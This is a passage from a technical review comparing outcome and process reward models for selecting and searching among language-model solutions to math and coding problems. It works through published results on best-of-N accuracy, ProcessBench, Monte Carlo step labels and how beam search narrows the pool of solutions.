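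Comparing common and rare wrong answers to the same question therefore requires the spread and upper tail of each group's scores as well as the mean. The same data could show a higher mean for common answers, which would support Bu and colleagues, and a heavier upper tail for rare ones, which would support Li and colleagues.

To supply the missing baseline for the frequency count, one could shuffle the scores among each question's wrong samples many times and record how often a rare answer scores highest. If rare answers score highest more often with the real scores than with the shuffled ones, the reward model overrates at least some of them; if less often, common errors have the advantage. Repeating this with different pool sizes would show whether the advantage reverses as $N$ grows, as it does in the Gaussian example.

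The count should also include the cases that matter for accuracy, where the pool contains a right solution but best-of-N returns a wrong one. A test of temperature could compare pools with the same numbers of right and wrong samples, so that only the variety of the errors differs. The large sets of saved samples that Huang and colleagues scored would be enough for most of these measurements, without generating new solutions.

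## Which selects better from the same samples, an outcome or a process reward model?

A fair test has each reward model select one solution from the same finished set. Early tests of this kind favored the process reward model (PRM) on competition math. Later tests found the two nearly equal on math, and an outcome reward model (ORM) selected best across other subjects.

### The first comparisons

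Uesato and colleagues are often cited for cutting reasoning errors among solutions with right final answers from 14.0% to 3.4%. That drop does not measure the gain from replacing an ORM with a PRM, though it is easy to misread that way. The 14.0% is for an earlier system, Google's PaLM-540B with no reward model. The 3.4% is for a generator that they trained further on solutions that an ORM chose, and an ORM also scored the final pool.

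Their direct comparison used one generator, 96 samples per GSM8K problem and a weighted vote.

| Selection rule | Wrong final answer | Reasoning error among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The PRM selected a correct final answer on about nine more of the 1,319 test problems than the ORM did. Its selections had correct reasoning in about two more of the 200 solutions that raters checked for each system, and the raters often disagreed. Both reward models clearly beat the vote, but the table gives little reason to prefer one over the other. They were also closely related, since the PRM started from the ORM's weights and was then trained on only 1,560 labeled solutions.

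Uesato and colleagues took all of those 1,560 solutions from problems on which the generator's majority answer was wrong, to get the most out of a small labeling budget. The most common answer to each problem in this training set was therefore wrong, so the labels would, if anything, have trained the PRM to score common answers lower.

Lightman and colleagues used much larger pools of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Best-of-N solved 78.2% of the problems with the PRM and 72.4% with the ORM, while a majority vote solved 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew as the pool grew.

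The two training sets were very different. The ORM learned from 100 random solutions per problem, about ten times as much data as the PRM had. The PRM's labelers mostly saw wrong solutions that the current PRM had scored highly. The PRM therefore had direct practice on overrated errors, which do the most damage in large pools. (Adding those solutions to the ORM's training data didn't improve it.)

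To remove this difference, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller reward models on the same solutions, using labels from the large PRM instead of from humans. One model was trained on the large PRM's label for each step, another on its label for the whole solution, and a third only on whether the final answer was correct. When selecting from 500 samples, the model trained on step labels did best at every training-set size, and the one trained on whole-solution labels beat the one trained on final answers.

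The experiment separates two advantages of process supervision. Its whole-solution labels no longer reward a right answer reached by bad reasoning, and its step labels also show where the first mistake is. But the labels came from a PRM that was already a good selector, so the result may not hold for labels from a weaker source.

Lightman and colleagues also tried the large reward models on recent science and math exams, with 100 samples per problem.

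| Exam | Problems | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The PRM beat the vote on every exam. The ORM beat the vote overall but lost to it on all three AP exams. Its whole advantage came from the AMC contests, where the most common answer was usually wrong. Li and colleagues found a similar difference between easy and hard problems.

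### Step labels without human labelers

Few groups can pay for 800,000 human labels, so most PRMs since then have used value labels. Computing these from sampled continuations is usually called Monte Carlo estimation. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) applied it to about 500,000 questions with known answers in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They sampled six to eight solutions per question and had a model finish each solution eight times from every step.

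A *soft* label is the value label itself, while a *hard* label is 1 if any of the eight continuations ends correctly and 0 otherwise. If each continuation succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of a hard label of 1 is

$$1 - (1-q)^8.$$

If the model recovers from a wrong step, or reaches the right answer by luck, 10% of the time, the step has a 57% chance of being labeled 1. Monte Carlo labeling can therefore mark wrong steps as correct on easy questions, as well as sound steps as wrong on hard ones.

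The last step's score doesn't depend on how hard the solution was to finish, but the product and the minimum of the step scores also take in the earlier steps' predictions of success. Suppose a right solution uses an unusual method, and its three steps have values of 0.3, 0.6 and 1. A wrong solution uses a familiar method, and its first two steps have values of 0.8 and 0.7, but the PRM mistakenly gives its last step 0.4. The wrong solution wins on the product, 0.22 to 0.18, and on the minimum, 0.4 to 0.3, while the right one wins on the last step, 1 to 0.4. So even in a fixed pool, a PRM trained on value labels can favor reasoning that the generator can easily complete. Hard labels weaken the effect, because a step with a value of 0.3 still gets a label of 1 about 94% of the time.

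Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend the last-step score for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, but their evidence is mixed. For three public PRMs of this type, average accuracy was 64.1%, 63.9% and 63.1% with the last-step score, and 64.2%, 64.2% and 64.9% with the product.

### Good selection without finding the mistakes

Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter PRM on three kinds of step label, then tested how well each version selected solutions and found mistakes. To test selection, they had each PRM choose among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct for each problem in seven sets. To test mistake-finding, they used ProcessBench, a benchmark where a model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is high only if the model does well on both flawed and flawless solutions.

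| Source of step labels | Labeled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human labelers (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two rankings are exactly opposite, though the differences in selection are small. None of the three PRMs matched a majority vote, which scored 66.2%.

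This is partly because best-of-N accuracy counts only final answers. If a PRM gives a high score to a solution with a right answer but a mistake in the reasoning, that counts as a success. A PRM that spots the mistake may instead pick a solution with a wrong answer. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with right answers and at least one wrong step. Averaged over its four problem sets, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd, an earlier collection of Monte Carlo labels, correctly located the error in 3.8% of these solutions, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on human labels. A PRM can therefore have high best-of-N accuracy even if it is poor at checking steps.

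Zhang and colleagues also saw signs that PRMs had turned into outcome models. For four public PRMs, including Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model, the lowest step score fell on the final step in over 40% of solutions. They attributed this to tuning PRMs for best-of-N, but training on value labels could equally explain it. A wrong solution's value drops to zero no later than its final answer, so a perfect value model would also give that step its lowest score, perhaps tied with earlier ones.

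Their remedy, *consensus filtering*, keeps a training solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the language-model judge put the first mistake at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions survived. The resulting PRM found mistakes far better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Selection accuracy barely changed. Their released PRMs, which use this filter, did better on both measures. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 67.6% at best-of-8, 1.4 points above the vote, and 73.5 on ProcessBench.

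They also tested their 72-billion-parameter PRM against an ORM of the same size, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, on identical pools.

| Pool | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 solutions from the 7B generator, seven problem sets | 68.9% | 69.3% | 66.2% |
| 8 solutions from a 72B generator, seven problem sets | 70.8% | 70.7% | 70.2% |
| 64 solutions from the 7B generator, six problem sets | 60.5% | 59.2% | 56.3% |

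The ORM leads at 64 samples only because of one contest, AIME 2024, where it solved 11 of 30 problems and the PRM solved 7. Without that contest, the PRM is ahead by about a point. On MATH500, the PRM scored 87.8%, the vote 84.2%, and the ORM 82.0%.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the models on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds mistakes, by having the ORM score each step separately. The ORM got an F1 of 38.9 and the PRM got 78.3, yet the PRM was no better overall at choosing right answers. A selector only needs to rank some right solution above the wrong ones, and apparently it can do this without identifying which step went wrong.

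### Fourteen subjects

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to law, health, history and other subjects in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. They trained four types of reward model from the same base models. The *discriminative* ORM and PRM output scores directly, as in the studies above. The *generative* ORM and PRM write a critique of the solution, then answer yes or no to whether the solution is correct. Their score is the average probability of "yes" over several critiques. The generative PRM critiques the solution step by step and stops at the first mistake.

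On math, with human step labels and 16 samples per problem, the results agreed with earlier work. The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, and both generative models beat both discriminative ones. The generative ORM did slightly better than the generative PRM. The smaller discriminative ORM did worse than a majority vote.

The ranking changed on MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. The generative ORM did best overall there and wasn't notably behind the others in any subject. The discriminative ORM and PRM were about equal, and the generative PRM wasn't competitive. The pattern held for solutions from four other generators. But the step labels for this test came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so label quality changed along with the subject matter.

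Lee and colleagues attribute the PRMs' decline partly to long solutions. If a PRM judges each step correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it gets through a sound 10-step solution without a false alarm 90% of the time. For 50 steps, the figure is 61%. They formalize this with the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and true scores. For a solution with $T$ steps, the expected square of this error for a discriminative PRM is at least

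$$(\sigma^2 - 2\gamma)\,T,$$

where $\sigma^2$ and $\gamma$ are constants describing the errors on single steps. For an ORM, the error has an upper limit that doesn't depend on $T$.

The theorem is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ORM's limit depends on the assumption that the random part of its error doesn't grow with length. This could be false if long solutions are harder to judge as a whole. In the experiments, the correlation across subjects between average solution length and improvement over the vote was −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the discriminative PRM, 0.40 for the generative ORM and 0.32 for the discriminative ORM. With 14 subjects, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. Only the generative PRM's correlation passes this threshold, so length seems to explain its failure at selection but not the discriminative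 PRM's.

A second argument is that PRMs do badly at predicting when a solution that contains a mistake will still reach the right answer, because their training usually treats everything after the first mistake as wrong. Lee and colleagues call solutions that recover this way "aha" solutions, on the view that the generator detected its error and corrected course. They make up 15.3% of ProcessBench.

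Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of solutions to show that PRMs are too lenient. Their paper credits a PRM for rejecting these solutions, while the other paper penalizes it. A low score is unjustified if a later step corrected the mistake, because the final reasoning is then sound, but it is right if two errors canceled out. Neither paper separates the two cases.

Noisy labels are another possible cause. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human step labels for math, the discriminative PRM got much worse at recognizing correct solutions, while the generative PRM held up well. The generative PRM's problem was how its training data was filtered. A critique was kept only if its verdicts matched the labels, and for the PRM they had to match on every step up to the first mistake. Long solutions seldom passed, and only 94,156 critiques remained, compared with 171,780 for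 the generative ORM. The generative PRM did worst in the subjects where its training solutions differed most in length from the test solutions. Requiring agreement on steps had improved the PRM of Zhang and colleagues, but here it also removed the long solutions that the model most needed in training.

### Training on both kinds of label

Two newer methods train one model on step labels and final answers together. In *Conditional Reward Modeling*, which Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, introduced, the model estimates $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ is the first to go wrong, given that the steps before it were right. The score for a whole solution is the probability that no step goes wrong:

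$$S = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - h_t).$$

Training raises $S$ for solutions with a right answer and lowers it for solutions with a wrong one. When the answer is wrong, training also raises the predicted probability that the first error is at the labeled step. An ordinary PRM's product has the same form, but here training uses the final answer to adjust the product directly, as well as the separate steps.

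All the reward models in their comparison learned from the same Math-Shepherd data. These are the MATH500 results listed under Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

| Selection rule | N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 46.2% | 45.2% | 44.8% |
| ORM | 51.6% | 51.8% | 49.2% |
| PRM | 54.2% | 55.2% | 54.6% |
| Conditional model | 53.0% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Conditional model, no step locations | 47.0% | 41.6% | 38.2% |
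| Coverage | 73.8% | 84.6% | 90.2% |

The PRM scored higher than the ORM at every pool size, and the gap was widest at 128 samples. In the results listed under LLaMA3.1-8B, the gap at 128 samples was smaller, with the PRM at 47.6% and the ORM at 45.6%, while the conditional model scored 50.6%.

In the fifth row, the conditional model was trained without the part that locates the first error. Its accuracy fell by almost nine points as the pool grew from 8 to 128 samples, although coverage rose by 16. This is the decline expected from over-optimization. Training with a tenth of the step locations brought accuracy at N = 128 back up to 47.6%, so step labels may help most by removing the overrated errors that come to dominate large pools. But the ordinary ORM lost only 2.4 points over the same range, so training on final answers doesn't always cause a steep decline.

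In the conditional model, a solution that has gone wrong stays wrong. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, drop this assumption. Their model estimates two probabilities for each step. The *break* probability $\alpha_t$ is the chance that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and the *repair* probability $\beta_t$ is the chance that it fixes an existing one. If $g_t$ is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step $t$, then

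$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,\beta_t.$$

Suppose the second step of a solution probably contains an error, so that $g_2 = 0.2$, and the third step corrects it, with $\alpha_3 = 0$ and $\beta_3 = 0.9$. Then $g_3 = 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.92$. Without the possibility of repair, the score would stay at 0.2. Training $g_T$, the value after the last step, on final answers also affects the estimates for all the earlier steps.

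Gan and colleagues averaged best-of-N accuracy on MATH500 across six generators and pools of 8 to 128 solutions. Accuracy was 74.4% with state propagation, 74.1% with the 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues released, 73.9% with an outcome-supervised value model, 72.1% with the conditional model and 69.1% with a standard PRM. A single sample was right 64.4% of the time.

Removing parts of the training shows which labels mattered for which task.

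| Version of the state-propagation model | Best-of-N accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of label | 74.4% | 65.8 |
| Final answers only | 74.2% | 56.2 |
| Step labels only | 72.0% | 58.3 |
| Both, without repair | 73.6% | 64.5 |

Adding step labels to final answers raised selection accuracy by 0.2 points, or about one problem in 500, but raised the ProcessBench score by almost ten points. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that locating mistakes and choosing right answers are largely separate abilities. The small gain in selection accuracy conflicts with the conditional model's steep decline without step locations, so the value of step labels for selection seems to depend heavily on how a model uses the final answers. Label quality may also matter, because Gan and colleagues took their final-answer labels from a set from which a language-model judge had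 already removed doubtful cases.

### Generators that write long chains of thought

Many newer generators reason at length, check their work and revise it before answering. A PRM that stops at the first mistake should do worst on this kind of solution.

The six generators in the study by Gan and colleagues included DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small model trained on a larger model's long reasoning. A single sample from it was right 51.6% of the time. Selection with the standard PRM lowered accuracy to 46.0%, while the outcome-supervised value model raised it to 62.4% and state propagation to 63.3%. The PRM released by Zhang and colleagues reached 61.0%, so step labels alone don't make a reward model fail on this generator.

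The single-sample figure is oddly low, given that Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, got 65.8% in the same test. A limit on output length may have cut off many longer solutions before they reached an answer. If so, part of the gain could have come from recognizing unfinished solutions, which is much easier than checking long reasoning. The study also doesn't report majority-vote results, so it can't show whether either scorer beats majority voting on this generator.

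Chen, Wang and colleagues compare PRMs with a majority vote on a long-reasoning generator, QwQ-32B-Preview, in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, but they use programming tasks and don't test an ORM. A PRM trained on math beat the vote on three of four benchmarks, and one trained on code beat it on two. The math PRM led the vote by about 1.1 points on average, compared with 4.7 points when a 7-billion-parameter coding model generated the samples and 2.4 when a 32-billion-parameter one did. The smaller lead with QwQ can't be attributed to long reasoning alone, because the generators also differ in ability.

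These results suggest that a PRM can still beat a majority vote on long reasoning, though not reliably. None of the studies compares an ORM, a PRM and a majority vote on the same pool of long solutions, so they can't show whether the ORM's apparent advantage on long solutions carries over to these generators.

### Which scorer agrees more often with the majority?

None of these studies reports how often an ORM's or a PRM's choice matches the majority answer. Their accuracy figures give only a lower limit on disagreement, because two selection rules that differ in accuracy by some amount must choose different answers on at least that share of problems. On the 500 MATH problems of Lightman and colleagues, the PRM disagreed with the majority vote at least 8.6% of the time and the ORM at least 2.8%. On AP Calculus, the limits are 6.7% for the PRM and 11.1% for the ORM. The true rates could be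 much higher, because problems that only the reward model gets right and problems that only the vote gets right cancel out in the averages.

Chen and colleagues report that PRMs prefer responses with similar underlying patterns. They used a reference model's gradients to compare responses to math tasks with responses to coding tasks, and found that the responses PRMs selected were more alike across the two subjects than the unselected ones. This doesn't show whether the selected responses resembled the most common ones for the same question.

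Saved pools with answers and scores would be enough to measure how often each scorer picks the majority answer, but a single rate would be misleading. Suppose the majority is right on 70 of 100 problems. One scorer picks the majority answer on 66 of those 70 and on 15 of the other 30. A second picks it on 60 of the 70 and on 21 of the 30. Both agree with the majority 81 times, but the second picks a wrong majority answer six more times. The comparison should therefore count the problems where the majority is wrong separately. It should also compare each scorer's rate with the share of samples that give the majority answer, which is how often a random pick would agree.

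## Does step-level search narrow the reasoning that survives?

If best-of-N returns a wrong solution, the pool may still contain a right one that a better scorer could find. When step-level search discards a partial solution, or *prefix*, it never generates the solutions that would have continued it, so a better scorer can't recover them later. As the search discards more prefixes, the finished solutions share more of their early steps.

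### Narrowing without any preference

A step-by-step search narrows the pool even if its scores are uninformative. Suppose the beam search described earlier, which keeps two of eight candidates at every step and generates four continuations of each, picks the survivors at random. From the second cut on, the two survivors have a 3 in 7 chance of sharing a parent, because three of the seven candidates left after the first pick are its siblings. Once they share a parent, every later solution begins with the same first step. The chance that the survivors still descend from two of the original eight candidates is 57% after the second cut, 11% after the fifth and under 1% after the tenth.

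Random pruning doesn't favor common steps, though. If the generator writes a certain first step 60% of the time, a randomly chosen finished solution will start with that step in 60% of runs. Pruning leaves fewer distinct paths in each run, but it doesn't change the mix of first steps across many runs. So a narrow pool of surviving solutions isn't evidence that the search favors common reasoning.

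Coverage falls when solutions share their early steps. Suppose a problem can be solved only after a certain kind of first step. The generator writes such a step 30% of the time, and half of the solutions that continue from it are right, so a single sample is right 15% of the time. Now suppose a search builds all its solutions on one first step, and its scorer picks a step of the right kind 60% of the time.

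| Finished solutions | Coverage, independent samples | Coverage, one shared first step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 30% |
| 4 | 48% | 56% |
| 8 | 73% | 60% |
| 32 | 99% | 60% |

The scorer doubles the success rate of a single solution. But when it picks a bad first step, all 32 solutions fail, so coverage can't exceed 60%. A real search with a wider beam can keep several first steps, which raises this limit but doesn't remove it.

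### Ahead at one solution, behind at thirty-two

Yu, Li and Wang found this crossover in real searches in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and guided each with two kinds of scorer, Yu's earlier outcome-supervised value model and a PRM trained on the public Math-Shepherd labels. The search kept a fixed number of prefixes, sampled eight continuations for each, and ended with that same fixed number of finished solutions. They compared the coverage of these solutions with that of an equal number of independent samples.

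On GSM8K, PRM-guided search with one finished solution scored more than 20 points higher than a single sample. By 16 solutions, it had fallen behind independent sampling, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, independent sampling overtook search guided by the value model at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

The results for DeepSeekMath on each difficulty level of MATH show the same reversal. The figures are the search's coverage minus that of independent samples, in percentage points.

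| MATH level | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

With 32 solutions, search had some of its largest losses on hard problems, where right solutions are rare and search is supposed to help most. When Yu and colleagues left level 5 out of the training data, making those problems unfamiliar to the value model, its loss on that level rose to 32.8 points and its gain with a single solution shrank to 1.2 points.

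Yu and colleagues suspect that noise and missing labels in the public data limited the PRM's performance. Math-Shepherd's step labels also come from sampled continuations, so both scorers learned to predict later success. For these reasons, the PRM's larger losses don't show that step labels are worse for search than final-answer labels.

The comparison holds the number of finished solutions equal, but not the amount of computation. The search generates eight candidate steps for every one it keeps, so it writes roughly eight times as much text as independent sampling. With equal computation, its single solution would be compared with about eight independent samples, and its 32 solutions with about 256. The comparison therefore favors the search in both cases. However, higher coverage doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, because a selector still has to choose among the eight samples, and a narrower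 pool might be easier to choose from.

### How the search lost its right prefixes

A search can fail because the generator never writes a usable step or because the scorer discards the usable ones. Yu and colleagues tested for these two causes in a search that used the value model to keep 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They had the generator finish each prefix 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and counted a prefix as valid if any attempt reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, depending on the generator and problem set, there was a step where valid prefixes were available and the search kept none of them.

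They didn't repeat the analysis for the PRM, though they expected similar results. The definition of a valid prefix is also lenient. One lucky continuation in 16 is enough, so some of the prefixes the search "lost" probably contained mistakes.

A further experiment suggests why the scorer did so badly. Instead of keeping the eight top-scored prefixes, Yu and colleagues drew prefixes at random, with better odds for higher scores. At the most random setting, a one-point difference in score changed the odds by only about 10%. This nearly random draw kept at least one valid prefix more often than the value model's top eight did. With DeepSeekMath, the advantage was 1.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH, and 11.2 on each of the two MATH levels held out of training.

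The value model's top eight may have contained more valid prefixes on average than eight random picks, while still being more likely to contain none. If half the candidates are valid, eight independent random picks are all invalid less than 1% of the time. A scorer that picks eight near-copies of one prefix, and is right about that prefix 90% of the time, keeps no valid prefix in 10% of cuts. Errors that similar prefixes share are therefore especially harmful in a search.

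Selection failed most often where valid prefixes were scarce. Any imperfect cut would produce this pattern, so it does not by itself show a bias against rare reasoning. For example, keeping 8 of 64 candidates at random loses a lone valid prefix 87.5% of the time, but loses all of 16 valid prefixes only about 9% of the time.

### A comparison at equal computation

Zhan, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning*, matched computation and measured both the pool and the final answer. Their main generator, Dream-7B, is a diffusion language model that starts with every token of the solution hidden and fills them in over 128 rounds, not necessarily from left to right. An unfinished solution therefore has gaps throughout instead of a missing end.

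The guided search worked as follows.

1. It made eight copies of the hidden solution and ran 64 rounds on each with separate random draws.
2. The PRM scored all eight, and the search kept the best one.
3. It made eight copies of the survivor and ran the remaining 64 rounds.
4. The PRM scored the finished solutions, and the search returned the best one.

This guided search took 1,040 model passes per GSM8K problem, compared with 1,032 for writing eight independent solutions and scoring them with an ORM. To measure the guided pool, Zhan and colleagues skipped the final selection and examined all eight finished solutions.

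| Method | Different answers in the pool | Coverage | Accuracy of the returned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples, ORM chooses | 4.31 | 81.05% | 75.13% |
| Guided search, PRM chooses | 1.75 | 67.30% | 65.18% |
| Resampling, PRM chooses | 3.95 | 77.89% | 65.48% |

Guidance lowered coverage by almost 14 points. Even a perfect selector would have scored only 67.30% on the guided pool, less than the ORM achieved on independent samples. The PRM still helped, given that a single sample was right 43.14% of the time and a majority vote over eight samples was right 60.05% of the time. But the same computation helped more when used to generate independent solutions, and with 32 candidates the ORM's lead grew to 12.7 points.

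The resampling control, a particle method, keeps several candidates halfway through instead of only the top one, and higher-scoring candidates are more likely to survive. This recovered most of the lost coverage but hardly any of the accuracy. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the PRM was also bad at evaluating finished solutions. They didn't test this directly by using the ORM to select from the resampled pool.

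Their other evidence for this conclusion is puzzling. When the PRM chose among eight finished independent samples, it was right 42.84% of the time, no better than a random choice. If it had been equally uninformative during the search, guided search would also have been right about 43% of the time, not 65%. They suggest that a modest advantage in pairwise comparisons may disappear when the PRM chooses among many candidates. But the same PRM reached 65.35% when choosing among 32 samples, where the advantage should be harder to maintain. This breakdown looks much less secure than the overall gap between the methods, which doesn't depend on it.

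Their programming test separates the two problems more cleanly. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, the PRM chose a correct program 65.47% of the time from independent finished programs, about as often as the ORM did (63.04%). When the PRM guided the search, accuracy was 50.88%. Since the PRM was good at the final choice, the drop of nearly 15 points must have come from guidance.

These losses may be larger or smaller in models that write from left to right. Copies of a half-filled diffusion solution share tokens scattered over its whole length, which may include part of the final answer. Copies made halfway through a left-to-right solution share only the opening, so we expect their answers to vary more. The PRM also had to score text full of gaps, and the search kept only one survivor, whereas a beam search usually keeps several. Zhan and colleagues argue that the distinction between a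 damaged pool and a poor final choice applies to any search that prunes on intermediate scores. That seems right, but the losses need to be measured separately for each search.

### No gain from a more elaborate search

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a left-to-right generator, on 23 sets of math problems. They paired it with the 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues released. One of the searches they tried was Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly picks a promising prefix, extends it, finishes the solution, and credits the finished solution's score to every prefix along the way.

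| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 8 | 71.4% | 82 million |
| Best-of-8, last-step score | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Keep the best of 6 next steps | 71.6% | 56 million |
| Keep the best of 20 next steps | 71.2% | 187 million |
| Beam search, 4 survivors | 71.8% | 202 million |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 million |

Neither beam search nor Monte Carlo tree search differed significantly from best-of-8, though they generated about 2.5 and 11 times as many tokens, respectively. Increasing the number of next steps considered from 6 to 20 more than tripled the computation but didn't improve accuracy.

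These results show no benefit from search, but they don't show serious harm. The search that used the fewest tokens used about a third fewer than best-of-8 and scored only 1.1 points lower. The average for Monte Carlo tree search also depends heavily on one set of multiple-choice science questions, on which it scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, tree search averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%. Cinquin and colleagues gave every set equal weight, so a set of 30 AIME problems counts as much as all of GSM8K. They also didn't measure the coverage or diversity of the search pools, so their study can't show whether narrowing explains the missing benefit.

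### How a doomed prefix outranks every viable one

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, explain mathematically how noisy scores make a search discard good prefixes. They call a prefix *viable* if some continuation of it reaches the right answer. Taken literally, this definition makes almost every prefix viable, because the generator can always correct a mistake by starting again. In practice, a non-viable, or doomed, prefix has to mean one from which the generator hardly ever recovers.

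They write the PRM's score for a prefix as its true value plus two errors:

$$\hat V = V + \beta + \varepsilon.$$

The bias $\beta$ is a fixed error for each prefix, with a known maximum size. The noise $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and is independent across candidates. Its standard deviation $\sigma$ is the same for all candidates at a given step. The maximum size of the bias and $\sigma$ may shrink at later steps but never grow.

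Theorem 1 covers a search that keeps one prefix at each step. Suppose the candidates include $N_v$ viable prefixes and $N_d$ doomed ones, and let $\Gamma$ be the largest lead that any viable prefix has over any doomed one before the noise is added. For any cutoff $\lambda$, the probability that the search keeps a doomed prefix is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N_v}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma+\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{N_d}\right],$$

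where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below $x$. The first factor is the chance that no viable prefix gets noise above $\lambda$. The bracket is the chance that at least one doomed prefix gets noise above $\Gamma+\lambda$, which is enough to cancel any viable prefix's lead and pass it. If both happen, a doomed prefix has the highest score. Since this holds for every cutoff, one can use the cutoff that gives the highest value.

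Suppose 16 candidate prefixes are scored with Gaussian noise, only one is viable, and its mean score is one standard deviation of the noise above each of the others. It outscores any particular doomed prefix 76% of the time. But the highest of the 15 doomed prefixes' scores averages about 1.7 standard deviations above their mean, which is more than the viable prefix's lead. By numerical integration, the viable prefix ranks first only 26% of the time, so the search keeps a doomed prefix 74% of the time. The theorem's lower bound on this failure rate is 49%.

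Even so, the scores help a lot in this example, because a random choice would keep the viable prefix only 6% of the time. As in best-of-N, this kind of noise reduces the benefit of selection but doesn't reverse it.

A larger set of candidates does not necessarily make a viable prefix less likely to rank first. If the generator adds 48 prefixes, all doomed, the lone viable prefix's chance of ranking first falls from 26% to 11%. If the share of viable prefixes instead stays at one in 16, so that 4 of the 64 are viable, the chance that one of them ranks first rises to 36%. Joo and Klabjan acknowledge that the effect depends on the share of viable prefixes. The danger they describe is greatest when a weak generator produces many doomed prefixes for each viable one.

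### Risk over many steps

A search has to avoid this failure at every cut. If each cut has a 5% chance of removing the last viable prefix, ten cuts remove it in about 40% of runs. Joo and Klabjan write in their summary that doomed prefixes become more likely to get spuriously high scores as the reasoning gets deeper. Their assumptions suggest the opposite for any single step, because the noise never grows at later steps, but the accumulated risk does grow with depth.

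Zhan and colleagues varied the number of cuts directly. Guided search on GSM8K was right 66.5% of the time with two rounds of scoring and 59.4% with eight, although eight rounds used slightly more computation. They ran most of these settings only once, but accuracy fell with every increase in the number of cuts.

Keeping more candidates at each cut lowers the risk of losing a viable prefix, because more doomed prefixes must outrank it before it is dropped. In the example with 16 candidates, the viable prefix is among the top four 61% of the time. Zhan and colleagues tested the effect on saved solutions. When the cut came halfway through, keeping only the top-scored candidate removed every lineage that later reached a right answer in 37% of cases. Keeping two reduced this to 23%, and keeping four to 10%.

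But these calculations assume independent noise. If the PRM overrates a whole group of similar prefixes, the group can fill the whole beam, and a wider beam protects much less. Joo and Klabjan recognize this problem, and their search method penalizes keeping similar prefixes.

Their experiments with ordinary PRM-guided beam search don't show a steady decline as computation grows. They compared it with best-of-N using the same small Skywork PRM, two small generators and four problem sets. With 16 solutions in progress, beam search scored lower than best-of-N in six of eight comparisons and higher in one. With 64, it scored higher in four and lower in three. The number of survivors also rose from 4 to 16, which may explain the improvement.

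This trend is the opposite of the one Yu and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. A search can fall behind in coverage as the pool grows while the accuracy of its returned answer still improves. Half of the comparisons use sets of only 30 AIME problems, so one or two problems decide several of them.

### Do wider beams help?

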